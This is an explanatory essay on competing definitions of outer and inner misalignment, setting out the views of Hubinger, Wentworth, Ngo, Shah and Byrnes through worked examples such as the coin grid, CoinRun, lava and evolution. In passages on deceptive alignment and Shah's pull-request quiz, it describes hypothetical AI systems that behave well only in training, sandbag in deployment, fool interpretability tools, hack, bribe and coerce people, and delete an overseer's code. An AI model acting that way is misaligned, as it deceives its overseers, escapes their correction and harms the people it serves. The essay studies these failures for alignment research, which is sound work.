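Hubinger replied that in supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, a perfect score requires getting every example right, however rare, so the mixture makes no difference. He conceded that this isn't true of reinforcement learning, where he proposed taking the optimal policy for the Markov decision process that the model will actually encounter over its existence. A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of an environment, with its states, actions and transitions.

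### One scan, two right answers

Wentworth replied that a perfect score is possible in supervised learning only if identical inputs always have identical labels. He gave the example of a system that learns to predict cancer from MRI scans. In a real data set, the same image probably never occurs twice, so the system can get every example right. In truly infinite data, images would repeat, and their labels would sometimes differ because a scan doesn't hold enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer. The system then has to give the answer that is right more often for each image.

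Suppose that a certain image comes from a patient with cancer 30 percent of the time in training and 60 percent of the time in deployment. An ordinary change of patients could cause this. The developers might have trained on routine screening, where 10 percent of patients have cancer, while a hospital uses the system on patients whose doctors already suspect something, 28 percent of whom have it. The odds of cancer before the scan then rise by a factor of 3.5, from 1:9 to 3.5:9. If cancer looks the same on a scan in both places, the odds after seeing this image rise by the same factor, from 3:7 to 3:2.

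In training, the best answer for this image is "no cancer", which is right 70 percent of the time. In deployment, the best answer is "cancer", which is right 60 percent of the time, and a system that still answered "no cancer" would be right only 40 percent of the time.

Now combine the two sources into one infinite data set, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the copies of this image that come from training. The fraction of copies with cancer is

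$$0.3\lambda + 0.6(1-\lambda) = 0.6 - 0.3\lambda$$

| Share of copies from training | Fraction with cancer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 0.306 | no cancer |
| 33⅓ percent | 0.5 | either |
| 25 percent | 0.525 | cancer |

If 98 percent of the copies come from training, the best system tells these patients that they don't have cancer, but if 25 percent come from training, it tells them that they have it. The inputs are the same in both cases, and so is the objective, which is to be right as often as possible. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't help, because the best probability is the fraction itself, which also depends on $\lambda$.

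Wentworth argued that this matters for real learners even when images never repeat, because they don't treat every image separately. Their inductive biases lead them to handle many different images alike, so those images behave like copies of one image with conflicting labels. In his opinion, if we assume that every input has one true label and that the learner can represent the rule connecting inputs to labels, we assume away everything that makes generalization hard in practice.

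Hubinger answered that this was the point, since he wanted a definition of outer alignment under which generalization problems disappear. Wentworth thought a definition should separate those problems out even when they arise. If seeing every input once isn't enough to prevent a generalization error, then that error counts as an outer alignment failure under a definition based on seeing every input once.

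Wentworth seems right that "infinite data" doesn't determine which models are optimal until someone specifies the mixture. But the view still holds if we extend Hubinger's proposal for reinforcement learning to supervised learning and judge the objective by what is optimal in deployment. The optimal system there answers "cancer" for our image, which is the best anyone can do from the scan alone, so the objective passes. A system that keeps answering "no cancer" has failed to generalize. Wentworth had suggested this repair himself and accepted the result as a valid definition, but he doubted that the term "inner" alignment was useful where no inner optimizer need be involved.

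With this repair, judging a rule requires knowing the deployment data, although the view began as a way to judge rules apart from any data. Suppose that one customer always keeps the coin at the bottom right and another moves it around. The corner rule is then outer aligned for the first customer and misaligned for the second, even though the code is the same for both.

### A model that memorises

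Hubinger tried to limit how much future data his definition covers, explaining in a footnote that perfect training and infinite data mean optimal performance on all the data the model ever encounters. Ngo objected that any model encounters only finitely many inputs, so it could perform optimally by memorising the right answer to each one, as a lookup table does.

Another reader pointed out that if lookup tables are never intent aligned, no objective can satisfy Hubinger's condition that all its optimal models are intent aligned. This is because a lookup table can be optimal for any objective that has a best answer to each input. Intuitively, a lookup table isn't intent aligned, because it isn't trying to do anything for anyone.

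Hubinger required only that the model give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives, at any point. He did not want to extend the condition to every input a model could ever encounter. He thought this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual.

A lookup table with a correct answer for every input it will ever receive, in deployment as well as training, never does any harm. Its answers don't settle whether it is intent aligned, because intent alignment concerns the objective that a model's behaviour reveals, and a finite record of correct answers fits many objectives. Similarly, the paths that Amin and Singh's agent took through a single maze fitted several reward functions. To choose among the objectives, we would have to know what the table returns for inputs it never receives. So the definition of intent alignment must either admit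 models that are right only on a finite list or include the counterfactual inputs that Hubinger wanted to leave out.

### The robot and the lava

In a well-known example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well in a training environment of dirt and grass. The robot then comes to an area with lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function has no penalty for it, so the robot takes the shortest route, through the lava.

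Shah used a variant of this example against Hubinger in the discussion under Wentworth's post. Hubinger had proposed calling a reward function outer aligned if it encourages good behaviour in the limit of infinite data, and a model inner aligned if it behaves well according to the reward function. Shah imagined a reward function that gives +100 for entering lava and a policy that walks through lava whenever it can.

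If the infinite data come only from the training distribution, they contain no lava. The reward function passes the outer test because it encourages good behaviour wherever there is only dirt and grass. The policy passes the inner test because the reward function favours entering lava. The system therefore counts as aligned on both tests, even though the robot burns.

If the data cover every possible distribution, the reward function fails to count as outer aligned, as it should. But then showing that any reward function is outer aligned requires an argument about every situation that might come up, which Shah thought was too much to ask. He preferred to treat good behaviour in all possible situations as a matter of inner alignment, so that people could check outer alignment by observing behaviour.

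Defenders of the view can accept that it is hard to show a reward function is right everywhere, because that difficulty doesn't make the definition wrong. In Shah's example the diagnosis is clear, because a reward of +100 for entering lava is a mistake in the code, and Alice could find it by reading the code without running the robot.

Alice's original reward function is a harder case. In the simpler experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has a separate indicator for lava, and the reward function doesn't penalize lava. In the story that motivates the paper, Alice's reward depends on a perception system that she trained to recognise other kinds of terrain. When the system encounters lava, its classification is meaningless, so the function still returns a reward, but an arbitrary one that nobody chose. If that reward happened to be very low, the robot would avoid the lava,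 and we would have to say that Alice's objective was right about lava by accident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in the light of the environment for which she wrote it. They describe a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares on it, and a reward function by a weight for each feature. If $w^*$ are the weights Alice really wants and $\tilde w$ the ones she writes down, they assume that

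$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

$\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\pi$ describes the routes the robot takes there when it follows the written weights, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment.

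The training environment has no lava, so every route there has a lava count of zero. Alice's true weight for lava is always multiplied by zero, so the probability that she would write this reward is the same whether that weight is −100, 0 or +100. The robot therefore can't learn her preference about lava from the reward she wrote. A robot that recognizes this and plans cautiously goes around lava, and in the experiments such robots did substantially better than robots that took the reward literally.

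This is nearly the opposite of the view that the objective covers every situation, because it gives a written rule authority only in the environment its author had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still call the failure a misspecified reward, even though the reward worked well in training. Langosco and colleagues cite the work as a case where misspecification resembles goal misgeneralization, because the designer's objective does well in training and fails outside it.

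That classification is easier to defend for Alice's robot than for the CoinRun agent. The literal robot in these experiments is a planner with the reward function built in, so its failure comes from the reward. A trained policy might also walk into lava, but the missing penalty would not be the cause.

### Where the reward has no value

Ngo says his test of scoring behaviour with the original reward function makes sense if the reward is very general or the new environment is similar to the old one, as when a program trained to play Go against other programs meets a human opponent. He is more worried about systems that remain competent after a large change, such as a move from simulation to the real world. There may then be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and a failure that is inner under one extension can be outer under another. He had already allowed for this in the discussion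 with Wentworth, where he called bad behaviour an outer problem if the training reward function "or a natural generalisation of it" would have rewarded it highly. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the test also depends on what they would have said about the new behaviour.

A definition in the discussion of Leong's *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024) requires only that outcomes would be good enough if the actual AI maximized the reward to the best of its abilities. The reward need not withstand unlimited optimization, so we can ignore situations that this system cannot bring about. Inner alignment is then whatever ensures that the system really tries to maximize the reward, including in novel circumstances. But the reward must still have a value in every situation the system can reach, and a capable system may be able to reach a great many.

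Asked how his definition could apply to a world that keeps changing, Hubinger replied that one can treat whatever happens as part of a more abstract state. He thought the real difficulty was that the reward function may not be well defined over the whole world. In such cases, he wrote, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

CoinRun's reward function is defined for every state of the game, but for nothing outside it. If someone used the trained network to steer a robot through a real building, the reward would be undefined, because a corridor is not a state of the game. Someone would have to decide what counts as the coin there, and two designers who agreed about every level of CoinRun could decide differently.

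## The view that the training distribution is part of the objective

CoinRun's training optimized the average number of points over the levels that the game generated. That average doesn't depend on what would count as a coin in a real building. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in a 2020 post that such an average is the objective. It depends on both the reward function and the training distribution, so designers who choose the wrong levels have the wrong objective, just as if they had written the wrong reward function.

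### Two ways to get a bad policy

Wentworth calls an objective outer aligned if it is a good proxy for what the designers want. When training comes before deployment, this means that every system that would perform well in training would also perform well in deployment.

His proof compares policies by their average total reward over the training distribution $D$:

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

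Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose training produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that behaves badly in deployment. There are two cases:

1. No policy has a higher $J_D$ than $\hat\pi$. Then a policy can be as good as the objective allows and still be bad, so the objective was wrong. This is an outer failure.
2. Some other policy has a higher $J_D$. Then training failed to find it, so the optimization was imperfect.

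If the objective is outer aligned, every policy that maximizes $J_D$ behaves well. Wentworth concludes that inner failures then come only from imperfect optimization. The proof works whether or not $\hat\pi$ does any internal search.

Wentworth took the formula from Hubinger, who had defined outer alignment by asking whether the policy that maximizes expected reward is aligned. Hubinger replied that he had meant the average to cover all data, not just the training data. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which data the subscript $D$ covers.

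On Wentworth's view, the agent's failure in the 3 by 3 grid is outer whether the code contains the coin rule or the corner rule. The coin is always at the bottom right in training, so every policy has the same $J_D$ under both rules. A policy that always heads for the corner gets the full 10 points under either one, but it misses the coin once the coin moves. CoinRun's failure is also outer on this view. This fits the proof that unseen rewards have no effect on training, because they don't affect $J_D$ either.

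Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, so to apply the proof sensibly we have to ask whether full optimization would have removed the failure. After its first successful episode, the grid agent reaches the coin in about 99.7 percent of training episodes, for an average of 9.97 points out of 10, so strictly it belongs in the second case. But more training would only bring it closer to 10 points, and it would still go to the corner when the coin moved.

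### Swapping labels and moving coins

Wentworth later defended the idea that an objective isn't well defined without a distribution. His best example is an image classifier. Suppose a programmer swaps the labels "true" and "false" inside the function that calculates the classifier's error. The classifier learns to give the wrong answer to every image, and anyone would call that a bad objective. If the programmer swaps the labels in the data instead, the calculated errors are the same and the classifier learns the same thing. Wentworth concludes that there is no distinction between bad training data and a bad objective.

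Something similar holds for how often each situation occurs. If $p_D(\ell)$ is the frequency of level $\ell$ in training and $J_\ell(\pi)$ is the average reward a policy gets there, then

$$J_D(\pi) = \sum_\ell p_D(\ell)\, J_\ell(\pi)$$

Doubling every reward in a level therefore has the same effect on that level's term in $J_D$ as doubling its frequency. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is at the bottom right in 99 percent of levels and at the top left in 1 percent. The two kinds of level then contribute at most 9.9 and 0.1 points to the average. Designers who think both kinds matter equally can make the coin at the top left worth 990 points, so that each kind contributes up to 9.9. They can also keep the rewards and generate both kinds equally often, so that each contributes up to 5. Both changes lead to the same ranking of policies. If the coin is always at the bottom right, the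 other levels have a frequency of zero, so no reward in them can change $J_D$.

This equivalence means that the same policy is best, but training may still find different ones. For example, a reward of 990 points in one level out of 100 gives much noisier updates than a reward of 10 points in every second level. Bad data and bad rewards may also need different repairs. Moving the coin during training helps the grid agent if the code contains the coin rule, but makes it worse if the code contains the corner rule.

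### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth illustrates his view with evolution, treating it as a training process whose reward is reproductive fitness. The training distribution is the environment of our ancestors, and the deployment distribution is the modern world.

He starts with organisms that do no optimization of their own. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread poorly on the mainland. The virus has no internal search, so the failure can't come from an inner optimizer. It is an outer failure because fitness on the island was a poor proxy for fitness on the mainland.

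Birth control is an outer failure for the same reason, and this classification depends on the absence of contraceptive pills from the ancestral environment. Humans do pursue goals of their own, but with no pills available, people who would have wanted them were as fit as people who wouldn't. Even perfect selection in that environment could not have favoured the second group over the first.

Masturbation, by contrast, was available to our ancestors. Wentworth presumes it lowered their fitness a little, since it involves "some waste", but not enough for evolution to remove it quickly. If evolution had found the fittest possible human, that human probably wouldn't masturbate. So he calls it a true inner failure, caused by imperfect optimization.

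This label depends on whether masturbation really lowered ancestral fitness. One reader, who said they had no medical education, suggested that it might have helped by clearing out old sperm cells before conception. If so, the fittest human might masturbate too, and Wentworth's example would not be an inner failure. The label for birth control is safer, because it only requires that pills didn't exist in the ancestral environment.

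It is also odd that the two behaviours get different labels, since the same motive lies behind both. People want sex for its own sake, not only to have children, and they didn't acquire a new goal when the pill arrived. Wentworth is classifying particular failures, so one person with one set of motives can be an example of both kinds. Whether that person's goals match evolution's objective is a separate question with a single answer.

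### How a policy can exploit training

Wentworth's standard example of an inner failure is a gene variant that is passed on more often than normal. When a parent carries one copy of a variant, half of the children normally inherit it, but some variants bias inheritance so that more than half do.

Suppose a variant reaches 70 percent of a carrier's children but also gives carriers 20 percent fewer children. If a non-carrier has ten children, a carrier has eight, and on average 5.6 of them inherit the variant. An ordinary variant with no effect on fertility would reach five of its carrier's ten children. The first variant therefore spreads while it is rare, even though it makes its carriers less fit. Evolution selects it because it exploits the way evolution searches.

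In AI, the worry is that an inner optimizer could similarly exploit gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Wentworth considers inner alignment conceptually easy because full optimization would solve it. In practice, nobody can search every possible policy, so the task is to build training algorithms that a policy can't exploit.

### A model that behaves well only in training

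A deceptively aligned model recognises that it is in training, behaves as training rewards, and pursues other goals once deployed. Wentworth argues that if such a model has the highest possible training score, the failure is outer, because the objective gives its top score to a system that behaves badly. If the model's score is lower, a better optimizer would have found a higher-scoring model.

Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes data that include every input, and under it deception never counts as an outer failure. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he calls deception an inner alignment problem if the model is a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise a problem of objective robustness.

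One reader of Wentworth's post gave an example in which every training input ends with a 0 and every deployment input ends with a 1. The reader argued that this difference alone amounts to replacing the objective "Be aligned" with "Be aligned during training".

We can give 1 point for each acceptable answer and 0 for each harmful one. An honest model always answers acceptably, while a deceptive model answers acceptably when the input ends in 0 and harmfully when it ends in 1.

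| Inputs on which we compare the models | Honest model's average | Deceptive model's average |
|---|---|---|
| All end in 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 percent end in 0, 1 percent in 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Half end in 0, half in 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Wentworth compares the models on the training inputs, which all end in 0. The deceptive model is optimal on those inputs, so he blames the objective. Hubinger also includes inputs that don't end in 0. The deceptive model is not optimal on this wider set, so he blames the model's generalization. They agree about what the model does and what the reward function contains.

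If the developers add inputs ending in 1 until they make up 1 percent of training, Wentworth's label changes as well. A model that is still deceptive now scores 0.99 out of a possible 1, so its deception results from imperfect optimization. Hubinger's label stays the same. The change in Wentworth's label reflects a real difference in training, which can now push against the deception. But a real model would have to work out from many small clues whether it is in deployment. Developers can imitate some of those clues, but if one reliable difference remains, the model can use it in place of the final digit.

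*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a post on systems that learn to predict, supports Hubinger's verdict. A model that answers every science and maths question correctly can't change its answers to work against us without getting one wrong. But we can't easily tell whether a model is optimal. A scheming model could answer correctly throughout training and validation (testing on held-back data), then deliberately answer less accurately in deployment. The post classifies this as an inner problem, which makes sense if "optimal" also covers the questions asked in deployment.

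### Ngo's objections

Ngo mainly objected that Wentworth's definition makes nearly every problem an outer one. Developers can never make training identical to deployment or simulate every kind of dangerous behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in a situation it never met in training, the failure counts as a fault in the objective under this definition.

If a policy maximizes $J_D$, changing what it does only in situations that cannot occur in training leaves its $J_D$ the same, so the altered policy is also optimal. If deployment contains even one new situation in which some action would do harm, then some optimal policy takes that action. The objective is therefore outer misaligned, whatever the reward function is.

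Wentworth answered that training and deployment may differ as long as the architecture is robust to the differences we care about. His example was causal structure learning, which tries to learn what causes what, not just which things occur together. This blocks the argument above, because a network with the right structure can't represent every altered policy.

Suppose the grid agent's designers had left out $v$, the weight for moving towards the corner, and kept only $u$, the weight for moving towards the coin. The layouts with the coin at the bottom right and the top left are mirror images, so the agent would be equally likely to reach the coin in both, whatever the value of $u$. No such policy could do well in training and fail when the coin moved to the top left. The same reward and levels would then be outer aligned for a network with one weight but not for a network with two. Wentworth's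 version of outer alignment thus depends on the network's design as well as on the reward and the data. It is hard to satisfy with large networks because they can represent a great many policies.

Ngo also suggested that the definition would cover dangerous behaviour that did come up in training, because if the optimizer didn't remove it, it must have made up too small a share of the data, which is a fault in the distribution. Wentworth has a better reply here. A behaviour that reduces training reward at all isn't optimal, so he would call it a failure of optimization, as he does with masturbation. The exception is a network too small to do well everywhere, whose best policy may do badly in rare situations to do better in common ones.

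Ngo's other complaint was about usage. He quoted Hubinger, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Vladimir Mikulik, who worked with Hubinger on the 2019 paper. All three describe systems that perform well on the training distribution and then pursue something else in new situations, and none of them requires the system to have exploited the training process. Ngo argued that people coined the term "inner alignment" to name this kind of generalization failure, so a definition that counts it as outer defeats the term's purpose. He added that in almost all plausible threat scenarios an AI gains access to capabilities that it didn't have in training, which makes those scenarios more like birth control than masturbation.

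Wentworth replied that he wasn't arguing about definitions, and that his argument worked under Ngo's own definition. Ngo had called bad behaviour outer if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded it highly. Wentworth argued that if the function would not have rewarded the behaviour, then training must have failed to optimize. This doesn't follow, because under the coin rule, a policy that goes to the corner after the coin has moved earns nothing there but can still have the highest possible score in training. The agent fails even though the reward is right and the optimization is perfect, which leaves bad generalization as the explanation.

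### The restated version

After the discussion, Wentworth added an update to his post that makes generalization a separate condition:

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalization error} + \text{full optimization} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alignment}$$

In this version, outer alignment means that the reward function would score good policies highly on the deployment distribution. If the policy is fully optimized, it scores well in training, and if there is also no generalization error, it scores well in deployment. Because the reward function is correct in deployment, a policy that scores well there does what the designers want. Wentworth accepted that these definitions divide the problem sensibly, but he found the names misleading.

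The drawback is that the grid agent's failure again has two possible labels. It is a generalization error if the code contains the coin rule and an outer failure if the code contains the corner rule. Wentworth's original definition avoided this by ignoring rewards outside the training distribution.

None of the three conditions involves internal search, and a network that does no search can violate any of them. Wentworth concluded that mesa-optimizers pose a separate problem only when they exploit flaws in the training algorithm. Hubinger agreed that generalization errors can occur without a mesa-optimizer and that his definition of outer alignment excludes these errors. He objected only to the suggestion that he had dropped mesa-optimizers from inner alignment. He reserves the term "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, so in his scheme a network that does no internal search can pursue the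 wrong goal and be neither inner nor outer misaligned.

*Confucianism in AI Alignment* compares designing good selection rules with trying to keep bad optimizers out of the system. Wentworth argues that even if developers kept out every misaligned inner optimizer, a bad selection rule would still select for the same behaviour, in systems that behave badly "by accident". A reader complained in the discussion that recommending the right rules was like telling programmers to write correct software. Wentworth agreed with the complaint but still held that a system which accepts a badly behaved optimizer will also accept non-optimizers that behave the same way.

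That is a good reason not to rely on detecting internal search, but training may still be more likely to produce one kind of system than the other. A network that causes harm skilfully in many new situations without search would need a very large number of separate rules, while a network that searches might need only a goal and a way to plan. A learner that prefers simple solutions could therefore favour the network that searches.

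Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, sees training as optimization under uncertainty, because developers don't have enough information to score every candidate fully. The algorithm's inductive bias fills in what is missing, and he thinks this is how inner optimizers get in. We can judge most inductive biases by their average error, but the concern here is rare, catastrophic errors, which Demski finds it natural to think of in terms of agents.

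Wentworth answered that such a problem is better classified as outer, since correcting the objective would fix the inner part, while fixing the inner part would leave an objective that isn't what we want. Demski thought the reverse also held, because if getting the inductive bias right is part of specifying what we want, then specifying what we want already requires solving the inner problem.

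## The view that the label depends on the feedback given in training

In the 3 by 3 grid, the agent trained with the coin always at the bottom right still goes to that corner after the coin moves. If we judge the written reward rule, this failure is inner under the coin rule and outer under the corner rule. On Wentworth's original definition, it is outer under both. A third approach is to judge only the scores the agent received during training, which makes the failure inner under both.

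In a 2023 essay, Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, classified failures by the feedback given on the actual training data. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the learned system generalized badly. The grid agent received rewards only for stepping onto the coin, which is what the designers wanted, so its feedback was good. The boat in CoastRunners received points during training for circling a lagoon, so its feedback was bad.

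| What decides the label | Coin rule in the code | Corner rule in the code |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule in every situation | inner | outer |
| The reward averaged over the training distribution | outer | outer |
| The feedback given in training | inner | inner |

### What the test leaves out

Shah sees two main advantages. The first is that nobody has to work out what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up, though we still have to consider actions the system didn't take in situations that did. Suppose a coding system could have left out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. To say whether the feedback was good, we may need to know whether the reviewers would have rewarded that choice.

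The second advantage is that the label is a better guide to the repair. Developers can fix the feedback after an outer failure, and after an inner failure they can train on more varied situations or otherwise change how the system generalizes. The written-rule test can lead them to correct a reward that never came up in training, which would produce the same system as before.

The corner rule shows a limit to this second advantage. The grid agent's failure is inner under the feedback test, so the designers add levels with the coin at the top left. If the code contains the corner rule, the agent earns 10 points in those levels for ignoring the coin, which strengthens its habit of going to the corner. The feedback is now bad, so the same failure counts as outer. More varied training helps only if the feedback is also good in the new situations, which the test does not check in advance.

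### Byrnes's defence

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defends a version of this split in *steve2152's Shortform*, a running page of comments he started in 2019. He limits his claim to reinforcement learning agents that plan with a critic and have a "behaviorist" reward, meaning one that depends on what the AI does and not on what it is thinking.

Suppose a programmer writes such a reward hoping that the AI will try to do X, and the AI ends up trying to do something else. Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment if the AI did the wrong thing and was rewarded, or did the right thing and was punished. He calls it a failure of inner alignment if the AI did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and was punished.

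He argues for keeping the distinction on practical grounds. If a reward already matches the wanted behaviour exactly, any other behaviour-based reward will sometimes favour the wrong behaviour, so replacing it seems likely only to make things worse. The programmer should look for the fault elsewhere, for example in the training environment.

Byrnes doesn't think good feedback is enough. Another participant on the page suggested that an AI could pick whichever action an all-knowing oracle scored highest. Byrnes replied that this works if the AI takes only reversible steps and undoes each one the oracle rejects, but that such an AI isn't planning. An AI that plans uses its learned critic to choose between plans, and the critic may disagree with the oracle about plans the AI has never tried. Such an AI could behave harmlessly until it deleted the oracle's code.

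The other participant objected to the word "inner" because it suggests that the reward contains one definite goal that the AI only has to learn. Many goals fit the same feedback but lead to different actions once the situation changes. For example, if a person gives the reward by pressing a button, the reward fits both "get the person to press the button" and "get the button pressed". Byrnes accepted the substance of this point, which he calls ambiguity in the reward signal, and counts it among the reasons inner alignment can fail.

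### The pull-request quiz

The result of the feedback test depends on how good feedback is defined, as Shah showed with a quiz. An AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that its maintainers merge or reject. Throughout training, human programmers correctly judge whether each pull request is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system receives a reward. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

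A second version of the story adds that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to make the humans think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world.

Shah asked a group of ten or more full-time alignment researchers about both versions. A majority called the first version outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner. These answers are hard to reconcile because the second version only adds information to the first. Someone who is sure that the deceptive version is inner can be confident that the first is outer only if they think deception is unlikely to have caused the failure. For example, someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the system in the first version was deceptive can be at most 60 percent confident that the failure is outer.

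Some of the researchers may have reasoned this way. One reader of the essay found the first version ambiguous but much more likely to be outer. Shah doubted this explained the pattern, because he expected most people to find deception reasonably likely. He suspected that researchers tend to answer "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes what goes on inside the model. Most failures involve both, so this habit can't classify them. The quiz was informal, and Shah noted that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it.

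Under the feedback test, the answers depend on what the programmers' feedback was supposed to achieve:

- If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both versions are inner, because the programmers merged only useful pull requests.
- If good feedback means rewarding good outputs only when the system chose them for good reasons, the deceptive version is outer, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to trick them. The first version is ambiguous, because it doesn't reveal the system's reasons.

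In the discussion of Shah's essay, Byrnes defended the first of these definitions. He considered both versions inner failures because neither includes a moment in training when the system acted against the programmers' intentions and still received a reward. He also thought that training on behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once the feedback takes account of the AI's thoughts. Shah replied that the terms still have meaning in that case if good feedback encourages doing the right thing for the right reasons.

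The stricter definition counts feedback as bad if it rewards good behaviour done for the wrong reason, and this moves many failures into the outer category. In Shah and colleagues' longer version of the pull-request story, the system wants humans to click "merge". At first it writes useful code because that is the best way to get merges, without any plan to deceive. Later, having learned about itself and its overseers from the Internet, it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to merge whatever it submits. It wrote good code for the wrong reason all along, so the feedback was bad from the start. Much the same is true of the grid agent, which reached the coin mainly because it was heading for the corner.

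To give feedback on reasons, evaluators need a way to find them out. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They warn that training might then produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* points out that rewards based on more than behaviour are rare in textbook reinforcement learning, although curiosity bonuses are one example. He thinks the innate drives behind human sociality and morality also work this way.

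Ngo expects more failures to count as outer if developers get better at rewarding or penalizing a network's internal activity, because those failures would then count as faults in the feedback. He regards this as good, because outer failures are easier to see and fix.

### When only some of the feedback is bad

A large amount of training feedback usually contains some mistakes, and the test doesn't specify how many make a failure outer. For example, suppose the code for the grid agent contains the coin rule, but a bug sometimes gives the agent 10 points for reaching the bottom right when the coin is at the top left. The designers collect many episodes from an untrained agent, with $u = v = 0$, and then make a single update from all of them.

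Each rewarded episode contributes to the gradient as calculated earlier. Reaching a coin at the bottom right contributes 15 for $u$, the weight for moving towards the coin, and 30 for $v$, the weight for moving towards the corner. Reaching a coin at the top left contributes 15 and −15, and a reward from the bug contributes −7.5 and 30. When the coin is at the top left, the agent prefers the first step towards it to the first step towards the corner if $u > 2v$, which works out as

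$$n_{\text{moved}} > n_{\text{usual}} + 1.5\, n_{\text{bug}}$$

Here $n_{\text{usual}}$ is the number of episodes in which the agent correctly earned a reward with the coin in its usual place, $n_{\text{moved}}$ is the number in which it did so with the coin at the top left, and $n_{\text{bug}}$ is the number of rewards given by mistake.

| Training run | Usual coin | Moved coin | Mistakes | Where the agent goes | Where it goes without the mistakes |
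|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 1 | corner | corner |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | corner | coin |

If any bad feedback makes a failure outer, both failures are outer. But in run A the agent would have gone to the corner even without the bad feedback, because the coin was so rarely at the top left.

Ngo's causal test in *Outer vs inner misalignment* handles this better. Under this test, a failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner if the system's inductive biases were. To make the test more precise, he suggests measuring how far the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure, perhaps with techniques that trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect on the misbehaviour, and clearly inner if a strong bias would have made it very hard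 to prevent by changing the rewards.

In run B, correcting 20 of the 120 rewards is enough to send the agent to the coin, so the failure is outer. In run A, correcting the one mistake changes nothing. The designers would also have to raise the reward for reaching a moved coin from 10 points to more than 90 to get the agent to the coin by changing only the rewards. That is a large change to rewards that already favoured the right behaviour, so the failure looks mostly inner. Byrnes's argument doesn't cover this case, because a reward of 100 points favours the same behaviour as a reward of 10 but trains a different agent.

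In the original grid, where the coin never moves, no change to the training rewards would help, because $v$ always changes by twice as much as $u$. The failure counts as inner on this test under both rules, as it does on the feedback test.

Run B also shows why the causal test is hard to make precise. Suppose the designers leave the bug alone and generate 50% more levels with the coin at the top left. They would expect 90 correct rewards and 30 mistaken ones from those levels. Since 90 is greater than 40 + 45, the agent goes to the coin. Changing either the feedback or the training distribution would therefore fix the failure, and it is not obvious which fix identifies the cause. Shah considered the causal test an improvement for informal thinking, but objected that failures often have no single root cause. He concluded that researchers should stop trying to classify arbitrary failures in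 this way.

Sometimes researchers don't know what feedback was given in training. Shah and colleagues could not tell whether a harmful answer from the language model InstructGPT was a case of goal misgeneralization, because they didn't know whether the people who rated its training answers had preferred such answers.

Ngo extends the causal test from behaviour to goals. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of those outcomes' value. For example, researchers at DeepMind found neurons in an agent playing the video game Quake III that activated when an opponent took the agent's flag. Ngo counts a misaligned goal as an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it.

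Ngo expects this to be difficult with highly capable policies, partly because policies with many different misaligned goals could plausibly earn as much training reward as an aligned one by acting deceptively. If so, correcting a few rewards for behaviour would not remove the problem, and the failure would be closer to inner than outer.

### Where training ends

The feedback test also requires a line between training and use. One of Shah's readers asked about a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe during training, although all its feedback is good and the situations it faces don't change, so there is no new distribution on which it could have generalized badly.

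Shah answered that one can choose a moment and treat every earlier input that produced an update as training data and every later input as test data. For a catastrophe, he would choose the moment when the system begins to carry out its plan. The test then applies as usual, even though training is still under way. He admitted that the word "generalization" would be misleading if every later input were identical to an earlier one, but he didn't expect that to happen.

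The choice of moment can change the label, as the tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues shows. The agent lives in a 10 by 10 grid that starts with 10 trees, receives one point for each tree it chops, and learns continuously without any resets. When there are fewer than 10 trees, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\!\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

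where $n$ is the number of trees standing, $n_{\max} = 10$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. With nine trees standing, a new one appears about 29 percent of the time. With one tree, the chance falls to about 9 percent, and with none it is one in a million. An agent that keeps most of the trees standing can therefore go on chopping indefinitely, while one that chops the last tree may wait a very long time for another.

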